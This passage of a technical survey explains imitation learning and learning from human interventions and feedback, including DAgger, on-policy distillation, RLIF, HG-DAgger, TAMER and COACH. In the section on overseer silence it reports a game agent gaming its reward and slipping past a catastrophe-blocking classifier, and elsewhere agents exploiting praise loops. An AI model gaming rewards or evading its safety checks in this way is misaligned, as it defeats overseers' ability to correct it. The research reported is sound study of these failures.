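| N demonstrations or episodes, a separate rule for each step, and no cheap recovery | None, or runs with an expert on call | H² |
| The same, with a deterministic expert and known dynamics | The dynamics | H^1.5 |
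| N demonstrations, one rule for all steps, and a deterministic expert whom the agent can represent | None | H if every step can earn a point; not at all if the maximum return is fixed |

Foster and colleagues also proved that under the assumptions in the last row, no method that can keep consulting the expert does better on every problem, even if mistakes are easy to fix. An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy, because the loss then shrinks only with the square root of N. If every step can also earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with H² again.

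In their experiments, cloned agents learned to walk as a simulated stick figure and to play the Atari game Beamrider, and longer episodes didn't significantly increase their loss. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew with length, but so did the complexity of the network needed to represent the expert. The experts were themselves neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so it could represent the expert's policy, which isn't guaranteed when a robot copies a person.

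### Why an expert on call can still help

Often the agent can't represent the expert's policy, for instance because the expert sees more than the agent does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested this by training agents that saw only part of the environment to imitate experts. The losses from cloning depended strongly on the horizon, while those from DAgger depended on it less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on the horizon in similar tasks where the clone could represent the expert's policy, so the paper suggests that the mismatch between expert and agent may matter more than a shortage of data.

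Continuous actions, such as the force a robot applies, are another difficulty, because the agent never reproduces them exactly. In an unstable system, small deviations grow, and one that grows by 10% per step is almost 14,000 times larger after 100 steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can avoid errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps.

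But with better recorded demonstrations, the expert sometimes doesn't need to stay available. The same paper shows that cloning avoids compounding errors if the expert's data are spread widely enough around her usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends collecting more exploratory demonstrations and using policies that commit to several actions at a time.

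Compounding errors aren't always the main problem, either. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) studied how many actions a robot should carry out before it looks again. The answer depended more on whether the expert's actions were based on the past as well as the present state than on compounding errors, which had a significant effect only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations.

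The strongest theoretical case for keeping the expert available comes from experts who make occasional random errors. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study how an agent can match such an expert's policy without the errors. If noise replaces 5% of the expert's actions, only about one in 170 demonstrations of 100 steps contains no noise. After a wrong action, the demonstration continues in states that a flawless expert might never have reached, so it shows little about how to do the task properly. In the worst case, the number of demonstrations needed grows exponentially with the horizon, and at 5% noise every extra 100 steps multiplies it by about 170.

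An agent that can query the same noisy expert avoids this. It follows its own policy, so the expert's errors don't push it off course, and it can average out those errors over many queries because they are random. The number of rounds it needs grows no faster than H². Sriraman and colleagues tested this on two tasks, adding 31 numbers modulo 7 and solving school maths problems. Cloning did about as well as their interactive method with clean experts, but much worse with noisy ones.

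The comparison also depends on how the expert's effort is measured. Foster and colleagues count whole trajectories, but an expert labelling the agent's states could label just one state per episode. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counts labelled states instead, and proves that querying the expert beats cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from. In its simulated control tasks, querying was better as long as a label given on request took only modestly more effort than a recorded one.

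### Practising instead of asking

An agent can also use its own practice to get more from a fixed set of demonstrations. In inverse reinforcement learning, it looks for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, then learns a policy that does well under it. Adversarial imitation trains the reward function and the policy against each other. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes a version that repeats three steps. First, the agent runs its policy without receiving any reward. The algorithm then looks for a reward function that scores the demonstrations as far above the agent's attempts as possible. Finally, it updates its model of the dynamics and finds a policy that does well under the new reward. Once no reward function under consideration scores the expert higher than the agent, the agent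 is as good as the expert under all of them.

The expert can leave after recording the demonstrations, but the agent then needs either known dynamics or many runs in the environment. Rajaraman and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that the well-known methods GAIL and AIRL solve problems defined in terms of known dynamics. In practice, these methods approximate the dynamics by sampling from the environment. In Li and colleagues' analysis, the agent uses the demonstrations to help estimate the reward and its own runs to learn the dynamics.

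Practice can therefore replace some demonstrations, but it may take a great many episodes. Li and colleagues list known results for environments with a finite number of states. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, these results imply that in the earlier example with 10 states, 4 actions and 100 steps, cloning needs 10,000 demonstrations to lose at most a tenth of the maximum return. One adversarial method needs only 1,000, but its guarantee requires four million practice episodes. The method may need fewer than its guarantee requires, but at ten seconds per episode, four million would take a robot over a year. Adversarial imitation is therefore most attractive when demonstrations are hard to collect and a simulator is available.

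### Demonstrations without actions

Videos of people driving or using tools are plentiful, but they don't record the actions. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025) prove that an agent learning from such data must also interact with the environment, even with unlimited demonstrations, and that halving the acceptable loss quadruples the minimum amount of interaction.

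For example, a machine might have two unlabelled buttons, one that keeps a light on and one that turns it off. A video of the light alone shows that the expert always keeps it on, but no amount of footage shows which button she is pressing, so the agent has to try them. If the video also showed her button presses, cloning would solve the problem without experiments.

The agent does not know how its actions affect the world, but it needs no further help from the expert. Moulin and colleagues' algorithm learns from a fixed dataset and from practice without a reward. A robot that already had an accurate model of its own body and surroundings could practice in simulation.

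### How far the expert's skill limits the agent

All these guarantees compare the agent with its expert, not with the best possible policy. Foster and colleagues' theorem applies to any expert who meets its conditions, good or bad, so an agent that perfectly imitates a poor operator will perform just as poorly. Demonstrations are weaker than a ground-truth reward in this respect.

An agent can sometimes outperform the expert it learns from. If it takes her most frequent action in each state, it will leave out her occasional slips, which is the improvement Sriraman and colleagues' method aims for. This approach can't remove a systematic error, such as always tilting the peg the wrong way. An agent that infers the expert's goal could pursue it more effectively than she does, if the demonstrations reveal enough about the reward.

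*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes another approach for language models, using two versions of the teacher, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after. A student could learn from the difference between them even if it is already more capable than both.

An agent can also perform much worse than its expert. The Mario planner was nearly optimal and had full access to the game's internal state, but the agent trained to imitate it used a simple linear model and received only image features. Even with DAgger, the agent got only about 70% of the way through an average stage.

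### On-policy distillation: a language model as the expert

DAgger takes a lot of work if a person has to label thousands of states, but for a language model the expert can be another model. Distillation means training a student model to match a teacher model. Ordinary distillation is behavioural cloning, since the student trains on answers generated by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the answers and the teacher scores every token. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) traces this method to interactive imitation learning, because the student is supervised in states it has reached.

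Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, which the AI company published in October 2025, describes a simple version. The student writes an answer, and the teacher computes how likely it would have been to write each token after the same preceding text. The penalty for a token x is

log p_student(x) − log p_teacher(x)

If the student gave the token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the penalty is 3.9. If the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero, and if the teacher's probability is higher, the penalty is negative and acts as a reward. The average penalty over text the student generates is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

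The teacher can therefore show where an answer went wrong. In one example, the student was asked how many ice cubes would be left in a hot frying pan and treated the question as pure arithmetic. The tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received almost none, because it followed predictably from what came before. The training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero, by contrast, gave every token in an answer the same credit or blame.

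On-policy distillation can take much less compute than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines cites results from the team behind Qwen3, a family of language models. The team started with a model that scored 55.0% on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours.

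In its own comparison, Thinking Machines then used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. Extrapolating from a trend, the company estimated that ordinary distillation would have needed about two million. By this estimate, which is less certain than a measured result, on-policy distillation needs a ninth of the computation if the teacher's answers already exist, and a thirtieth if the teacher still has to generate them.

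In another experiment, the company trained a model with reinforcement learning and used it to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy reached its teacher's level with 50 to 100 times less computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher, which had already found the strategies the copy learned. On-policy distillation therefore takes little computation to pass on a skill that some model already has.

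The teacher can even be an earlier version of the model itself. Thinking Machines trained a model on internal company documents, which raised its score on questions about them from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Using the original model as the teacher then brought instruction-following back up to 83% and raised the document score further, to 41%.

The student must already have some chance of writing what the teacher would write, because the teacher assesses only what the student produces. Thinking Machines therefore begins with ordinary distillation and then switches to on-policy distillation. *A Brief Overview* (2026) adds that training can become unstable if the student is too weak to approximate its teacher. The teacher may also have to judge text quite unlike its own. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng,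 2026) treats when the teacher's guidance stays reliable as a central question for the method.

The developer also needs the teacher's token probabilities, which are easy to get if the teacher's weights are public. A teacher that returns only text can still correct, criticise or rank the student's answers.

Foster and colleagues show that querying the expert has no general advantage over cloning when the agent can represent the expert's policy, which makes the success of on-policy distillation surprising. A student much smaller than its teacher may be unable to represent the teacher's policy, which could explain the success. If the two have the same architecture, Sriraman and colleagues' explanation is more plausible. They describe the teacher as a noisy expert, because it chooses its tokens partly at random and sometimes makes mistakes.

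Running a teacher model costs money, but the teacher doesn't need to assess everything. In *Spend Teacher Tokens Where They Matter*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) had student models attempt each maths problem several times and kept only the problems with both successes and failures. The teacher then concentrated on the failed attempts in which the student's internal activity diverged most persistently from that in a successful attempt. It read only 3.5% to 5% as many tokens as in ordinary on-policy distillation, and the students did about as well. Choosing the attempts requires knowing which answers are right, so the method needs a ground-truth reward as well as a teacher.

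## What can be learned from interventions?

People find it tiring and unnatural to label every state the agent reaches, as DAgger requires. Intervening takes less effort, because the overseer takes control only when something is going wrong. The agent can then copy her correction, or it can learn from when she chose to step in, though the second approach works only if her timing is right.

### Copying the correction

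DAgger can require an expert to steer a car that doesn't always respond to her. In one version, the agent drives while a computer records how the expert turns a wheel that has no effect. In another, a weighted random choice at every step decides whose action the car carries out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that the expert feels the missing response as a lag in the controls and changes how she steers, so the agent learns from distorted labels.

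In the "human-gated" version of DAgger, the agent drives until the expert judges the situation unsafe. She then takes over completely, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The computer records her actions only during these recoveries, and training otherwise proceeds as in standard DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They first cloned a policy from 10,000 of the expert's actions, then improved it over five rounds with up to 2,000 more actions in each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger's results became unstable in the later rounds, when the agent had control more of the time, which fits the lag explanation but doesn't prove it. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times and collided once, DAgger's policy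 left the road once and collided once, and HG-DAgger's policy stayed on the road without colliding. Kelly and colleagues caution that the real-car data were too limited for firm conclusions.

HG-DAgger uses the timing of takeovers only to estimate risk. It trains several networks, measures how much they disagree whenever the expert takes over, and averages the later measurements to set a threshold. In simulation, the finished policy collided 12 times as often when it started from states with disagreement above this threshold as from states below it. But the policy learns only from the expert's recoveries, not from what made them necessary. The *RLIF* paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. An agent that copies her learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

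### Learning from the timing

*RLIF* is based on the observation that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. It gives a reward of −1 to the transition just before a takeover and 0 to every other transition, then applies ordinary reinforcement learning. The training data also includes the overseer's corrections, but as records of what happened rather than examples to copy.

The penalty also affects earlier actions. With the paper's discount factor of 0.99, an action followed by a takeover 10 steps later has a return of −0.90. If the takeover comes 50 steps later, the return is −0.61, and if it never comes, the return is 0. The agent therefore learns to stay away from situations that lead to takeovers. An arm that does nothing would also earn 0, the highest possible return, unless the operator takes over when the arm makes no progress.

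The simulated tests used experts of varying skill. A program acted as the overseer, and for RLIF it usually took over when a value function scored the expert's action clearly higher than the agent's. The tasks were turning a pen with a robot hand and making two figures, a walker and a hopper, move forward. A score of 100 equals the performance of a reference expert.

| Task and expert's level | RLIF | RLIF with random timing | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
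|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 78 |
| Pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 9 |
| Walker, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
| Hopper, about 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

RLIF's advantage is largest when the expert is weak. On the pen task with the weakest expert, it scored 64, while HG-DAgger scored 29 and DAgger 9. Behavioural cloning scored 54, so both interactive imitation methods did worse with a weak expert's help than cloning did without it. When takeovers came at random moments, RLIF's score fell to 28, which suggests that most of its advantage came from their timing.

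The comparison isn't entirely even, because HG-DAgger's simulated expert took over when the agent's action differed too much from its own, whether or not the difference affected the outcome. The methods therefore differed in when they got help as well as in how they learned from it. A baseline also beat RLIF in one case, the walker with the strongest expert, where a version of HG-DAgger in which the expert controlled about 85% of the steps, at random times, scored 112.7 against RLIF's 109.0. The gap is smaller than the variation between runs, but the result makes sense, because copying is a good strategy when the expert is excellent and controls most of the steps.

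Another experiment on the walker varied the overseer's judgment and skill separately. RLIF scored 103 when she was a poor operator but a good judge, and 34 when she was poor at both. When she was an excellent operator but a poor judge, it averaged 79, and the results varied widely between runs.

In two tests on a real robot arm, people supplied the interventions, and the arm learned from camera images after starting with five imperfect demonstrations. After six rounds of training, which took 20 minutes including resets, the arm inserted a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in all 20 test attempts. After seven rounds, it unfolded a cloth in 95% of attempts. The peg result leaves some uncertainty, because a policy that works 86% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding 20 times in a row.

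### Why good judgment can make up for poor skill

The *RLIF* paper also proves a bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ min(G_judge, G_expert) + δε/(1 − γ)

G_expert is how far the expert's policy falls short of the best one. G_judge is the same gap for the policy she judges by, which may be better than anything she can do herself. δ is the smallest loss of value that makes her intervene, and ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from those of the two policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger has G_expert in place of the minimum.

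Suppose the agent can earn up to one point per step and γ is 0.99, so the highest possible return is 100. The expert falls 50 points short when she operates the robot, but judges by a policy that falls only 5 points short. If δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.2, the last term is 2. RLIF's shortfall is then at most 7 points and DAgger's at most 52.

This depends on the overseer taking over mainly when the agent makes mistakes. The theorem assumes that she steps in with probability β when the agent's action is worse than she tolerates, and with probability 1 − β when it isn't, where β is above 0.5. At β = 0.95, a bad action has an average penalty of 0.95 and a good one 0.05, so the agent can easily tell them apart. At β = 0.5, both have the same average penalty, so the agent can't learn anything from when she takes over. An overseer can also be consistently wrong. If she takes over at every roundabout because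 roundabouts make her nervous, the agent will learn to avoid them.

The theorem also assumes that the expert's own policy would not prompt takeovers. This is hard to reconcile with an overseer who judges the task well but performs it badly, because she would object to her own performance if she judged it.

### Getting more from each takeover

An agent that makes a mistake at one step will often repeat it at the next. In HG-DAgger, the expert corrects only the states in which she is in control, so she may have to correct the same mistake many times. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) uses a forecast to extend each correction to states the agent hasn't reached yet.

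Their system predicts where the agent will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it keeps repeating its current action. The overseer sees this path on a screen and takes over if it leads to a crash. The system then assumes that her action would also be better than the agent's in the first few predicted states. For example, if a car is drifting off the road and she steers left, steering left is probably still better than drifting one or two steps later, but ten steps later the car might need a much sharper turn. The policy trains on these comparisons and also clones her actual corrections.

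In a driving simulator with human overseers, the method reached a 76% success rate after 10,000 steps, of which people controlled 2,900. Training took 12 minutes. The best competing method reached 46% with 4,900 human-controlled steps. Behavioural cloning from 20,000 steps of human driving never completed the route.

A second set of experiments used a program as the expert to test what the comparisons contributed. The full method reached 81%, cloning the corrections alone reached 42%, and imitating the expert's action in the predicted states reached 36%. In those states, the expert's action wasn't accurate enough to copy, but it was still better than what the agent would have done. Extending the comparisons from two predicted states to four improved the results, but going much further made them worse. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert always knows and demonstrates the best correction,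 and they tested the method only in simulation.

The robot's behaviour before a takeover can also provide comparisons. Wang and Fitzgerald assumed that each state is worse than the one before it until the person steps in. They also tried assuming that the states first improve and then get worse. They used 876 corrections by 120 people who watched a robot arm pick up objects and put them down.

Assuming a steady decline worked best for forecasting when a person would step in, with an average error of about a second. Comparing the person's path with the robot's planned path, point by point, was particularly useful for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. A model that combined the two did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections it hadn't seen. Comparing neighbouring moments also worked better than comparing every pair, which suggests that a takeover is better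 evidence about a recent decline than about everything the robot did before it. But Wang and Fitzgerald did not train a policy, and their models learned to infer goals from examples where the true goal was known. Whether a robot would need fewer corrections after learning this way remains untested.

### The cost of watching

All these methods need someone to watch the agent closely. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) measured how much time this takes when the overseer must prevent every catastrophe. A person watched agents learn three slowed-down Atari games. Whenever an agent chose a catastrophic action, the person blocked it and substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the paddle coming too close to the bottom of the screen. After about four hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions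 took over the blocking.

The person's time is

time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed to train the classifier

For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The agent was a beginner, so it tried a catastrophic action about once in every 166 observations. As an agent gets safer, learning from its remaining errors takes longer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid catastrophic actions, it tried one only about once in 100,000 observations, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take about 110 days of continuous watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent might need 100 million frames to find all the dangerous ledges, Saunders and colleagues estimate at least a year.

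The classifier prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the catastrophes were more varied, it cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, the agent had to cause one occasionally to relearn how bad it was, so the blocking had to continue even after the agent had mastered the game.

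Slowing down a game gives the overseer time to react, but this is rarely possible with a moving car or robot. Kelly and colleagues note that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where people can't spot danger and respond quickly. If a robot receives ten commands a second and the overseer takes half a second to react, the robot carries out five more commands before the overseer intervenes. RLIF then penalises the last of these instead of the one that caused the problem, so the agent needs more experience to trace the cause. Cai and colleagues' system helps by displaying a predicted path, which shows the overseer trouble up to a second ahead.

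The overseer also has to control the machine at full speed, sometimes with a second person there for safety. In Kelly and colleagues' test car, a safety driver watched the road while another person, who could see the simulated obstacles, drove with an extra steering wheel and pedals.

### Letting the robot decide when to hand over

Constant watching is impractical if one person looks after many robots or has other work to do. The robot can instead ask for help, but each request interrupts her. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the overseer as

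B = L × C + D

where C is the number of switches between human and robot control, L is the time each switch takes, and D is the time she spends in control. Time is in units of one action. If she takes over ten times for two actions each, she makes 20 switches and the burden is 20L + 20. If she takes over twice for ten actions each, it is 4L + 20. When a switch takes as long as five actions, that is 120 compared with 40, although she performs 20 actions either way.

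An earlier method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict when the robot's action would differ too much from the human's, and hands control to the human at those moments. The robot often takes control back too soon and then has to hand it over again. LazyDAgger returns control to the robot only when its proposed actions closely match the human's. During training, it also adds noise to the human's actions so that the human demonstrates the task from a wider range of states. LazyDAgger switched control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger on three simulated movement tasks.

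Hoque and colleagues also compared the two rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, without any further training. LazyDAgger's rule succeeded in eight trials out of ten, and SafeDAgger's in two. Across all ten trials, LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions, while SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 actions. LazyDAgger's rule thus puts less burden on the human if a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as an action. The overseer no longer has to watch all the time, but this relies on the robot recognising its own mistakes, and in LazyDAgger's two failed trials the robot didn't ask for help when it needed it.

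*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) automates most of the correcting as well. A learned controller chooses between letting the robot's policy continue, steering the arm back towards a successful demonstration, and running a scripted plan for the task. The controller learns from the task reward minus a penalty for using assistance. It leaves the policy to work alone at regular intervals, because assistance could otherwise hide how much the policy had improved. A person can still take over in an emergency.

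On five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel, policies trained with UniIntervene++ succeeded 89.7% of the time on average, compared with 83.7% for the best competing methods. One of these, HIL-SERL, combines human takeovers with a success reward. People controlled 54% of the training steps with HIL-SERL and 0.77% with UniIntervene++.

Automatic or human assistance still controlled 56% of the training steps, and without the scripted plan, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks where Lin and colleagues tested this. Choosing between the three options at random, with fixed probabilities, still gave success rates of 75% and 80%, compared with 88% and 85% for the learned controller. Much of the human work therefore moved from training to preparation, because someone had to provide the demonstrations, the reward and the plan. The 0.77% counts only the time when a person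 was in control, not any time spent watching in case of an emergency.

### What does silence mean?

The overseer does nothing most of the time, and methods differ in how they treat this. HG-DAgger adds nothing to its training data while the agent is in control, so inaction counts as neither approval nor disapproval. RLIF gives these steps a reward of 0, the highest available, so inaction counts as approval. Saunders and colleagues' classifier also learned to treat every unblocked action as safe.

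But the overseer may have been distracted, and under Saunders and colleagues' rule, every catastrophe she misses becomes an example of safe behaviour. An agent searching for rewards can find the resulting gaps. In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the agent replay part of the easy first level and collect more points. An early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but the agent later discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen to be killed. After the researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, the death rate fell by a factor of 20.

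The fault may also be invisible when it happens. When an agent loses a point in Pong, its decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier, when nothing looked wrong. An overseer watching a peg can't see the force building up behind it. For this reason, Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the overseer could prevent at the last moment. RLIF can in principle pass the penalty for a later takeover back to the error, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a takeover 300 steps later lowers the return by only 0.05.

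An overseer who sees a problem may still wait because she expects the robot to recover. Wang and Fitzgerald describe an earlier method, MILE, that allows for this by modelling both what the person wants and what she expects the robot to do. Under that model, a lack of intervention can reflect trust in the robot rather than approval of its latest action.

An overseer's silence is least reliable as a sign of good behaviour early in training, when the agent has most to learn. Suppose an overseer pays attention 70% of the time, notices 80% of bad actions when she does, and never interrupts a good one. She then stops 56% of bad actions. Early in training, when half of the agent's actions might be bad, 31% of those she lets pass are still bad. Later, when only a tenth of its actions are bad, about 5% of those she lets pass are. A developer can estimate these rates by replaying some of the unchallenged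 behaviour and asking the overseer whether it was good, but she is then giving evaluations as well as intervening.

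## What can be learned from evaluations of the agent's behaviour?

If a trainer presses "good" as well as "bad", the agent doesn't have to guess whether her silence means approval, but it still has to interpret each press. Researchers have interpreted the same press in three different ways, and depending on which interpretation the agent uses, it can learn the task in minutes or never finish it.

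### Three readings of "good"

- A reward. The press is worth points, and the agent maximises the discounted total over time, as it would with a ground-truth reward.
- A judgment of the action's long-run value. The trainer has already considered where the action leads, so the agent only has to pick the action it expects her to rate highest now. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built a method called TAMER on this reading.
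- A judgment relative to the agent's current policy. "Good" means "better than what you usually do", which makes it an advantage. This is the basis of COACH, a method by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*.

Suppose a robot has to walk down a corridor and through a door three steps away, which ends the episode. Its trainer gives 1 point for every step towards the door, including the last, and ignores steps back. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking straight through the door earns

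1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.97

Stepping forward and back forever earns

1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50

An agent that sums the points will therefore never go through the door. To change that with praise alone, the trainer would have to give about 50 points for the last step.

Under the second reading, the robot compares 1 point for a step forward with 0 for a step back, so it walks forward each time and gets through the door in three steps. Under the third reading, every "good" makes a step forward more likely, so the robot also learns to reach the door. Once it always walks forward, a step forward is no better than its usual behaviour, and the trainer can stop pressing "good".

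### Why praise makes a poor reward

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to respond to single steps by virtual dogs, on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to treats (+1). The dogs were supposed to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Feedback from 36 of the people contained at least one loop of steps that a dog could repeat for a net gain in reward. Some people praised any step along the path, even in the wrong direction. Others praised only correct steps, including steps out of the garden, so a dog could gain reward by repeatedly going in and out.

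Each step came from a different dog, so nobody saw a dog exploit a loop. In later experiments, where the dogs improved over time or learned from the feedback, people still used praise mainly to signal which actions were right.

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, showed that agents trained to maximise total human feedback can fail at their task. They took feedback that 19 people had given to a simulated car, which had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and trained new agents to maximise the feedback these people would probably have given. With no discounting, all 19 agents got the worst possible score, although they collected more predicted praise than agents that considered only the next piece of feedback. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the 19 got the worst possible score.

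The trainers had originally taught an agent that chose actions only for the next press, and they might have taught a more far-sighted one differently. Knox and Stone therefore had 42 other people train agents in a small maze, with each agent using the discount factor under test during training. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 35 people gave feedback that let an agent collect net positive reward by repeating a loop. A likely cause is that people tend to praise more than they punish. In two earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers did so, including eight whose Tetris agents cleared fewer than ten lines a game.

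Part of the problem is that the agent receives no more praise once the episode ends. If the robot in the corridor instead returns to the start whenever it goes through the door, it earns a point at every step by walking forward, but only at every second step by going back and forth. In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) found that removing the end of the episode in this way let agents learn successfully from long-run human reward. But the excess of praise caused problems again when the agent updated its estimates mainly for nearby states, which Knox and Stone expected to be necessary in more complex problems.

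Another drawback of looking only at the next press is that the agent learns what to do in each state but not the goal of the task. If someone blocks the corridor, an agent that knows the goal can plan another route, while one that has only learned to walk forward needs new feedback.

### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

TAMER learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback on action a in state s. It repeats these steps:

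1. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.
2. The trainer watches, and may press a key for "good" or "bad".
3. If she presses one, the agent computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a), where h is her feedback, and adjusts its prediction to reduce it.
4. If she presses nothing, the prediction stays the same, because she may have stopped paying attention.

This is supervised learning, and the agent needs no separate exploration strategy as long as the trainer knows which actions are bad. If she keeps punishing the action the agent chooses, that action's predicted feedback eventually falls below that of another action, which the agent then tries.

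People take time to react, so when the agent acts quickly, a press may be a response to an action several steps back. TAMER gives each recent action a share of the credit equal to the probability that the press was about it. In the car task, an action lasted about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that the trainer's delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. If she presses just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The agent averages its predictions for these actions, weighted by their shares, compares the average with the press, and corrects each prediction in proportion to its share.

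Knox and Stone tested TAMER on Tetris with nine trainers. Their instructions to trainers listed about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real session. By the third game, the agents cleared 66 lines on average. A reinforcement learning method that updated its estimates from experience cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. The method with the best final result searched directly for a good policy. It learned nothing in its first 500 games but eventually cleared over 580,000 lines per game. Human feedback helped the agent learn quickly, but the best agent trained on the game's own score eventually performed much better.

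The original TAMER used a linear model, which can't learn much from raw images. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced this model with a neural network, which they tested on the Atari game Bowling. They first trained part of the network to compress the screen images into 100 numbers, using recordings of random play. The agent also stored all the trainer's feedback, typically about 1,000 button presses in a session, and trained on each press repeatedly.

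Nine people each trained an agent to play Bowling for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed the trainers' own average after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15, and six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. Two standard reinforcement learning methods failed to learn the game even with 50 to 100 million steps of practice, probably because its reward is sparse. The trainers' own scores came from only two games each, which were also their introduction to the game, so the comparison with the professional is stronger evidence that people can teach a skill they don't have.

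### COACH: better than before

TAMER assumes that the same action in the same state deserves the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with another virtual dog. Three groups of people watched it complete a walk twice, and it did badly for one group, acceptably for another and well for the third. All three groups then watched it complete a third walk acceptably. They gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. The first step of the third walk got an average of +9.8 from people who had seen the dog do badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it do acceptably, and −10.8 from those who had seen it do well. The step was the same for all three groups, so the feedback depended on what the dog had done before.

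The advantage captures this kind of dependence:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the agent's expected return if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is its expected return if it follows that policy from state s onward. Suppose three actions lead to returns of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is about +5 while the agent nearly always picks the worst action and about −5 once it nearly always picks the best. A trainer can therefore praise a mediocre action early on and punish it later without contradicting herself.

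The match isn't exact, however, because people gave −18.3 to dogs that repeated their usual behaviour, which has an advantage of zero. The experiment is good evidence that people judge behaviour against what they have already seen, but weaker evidence that they report an advantage. Knox and Stone had suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, and recommended models that can keep adapting to new feedback.

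COACH uses the press directly to change the policy:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, α is the step size, f is the feedback, and the last term is the direction of change in θ that raises the probability of action a. This is a standard reinforcement learning update with the trainer's feedback in place of an estimated advantage.

To allow for reaction time, COACH applies each press to the action taken d steps earlier. The right value of d varies. MacGlashan and colleagues used six steps, or 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) used one step of just over a second. COACH also keeps an eligibility trace, a running sum of the update directions for past actions in which older actions count for less and less, so one press can strengthen a whole sequence of actions.

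MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, and the trainer's feedback applied to its past actions, with less weight on older ones. For presses of +1 and −1, this weight halved about every half second back in time, while for a press of +4 it took almost four minutes to halve, so a +4 rewarded nearly everything the robot had done in the session. In one case, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

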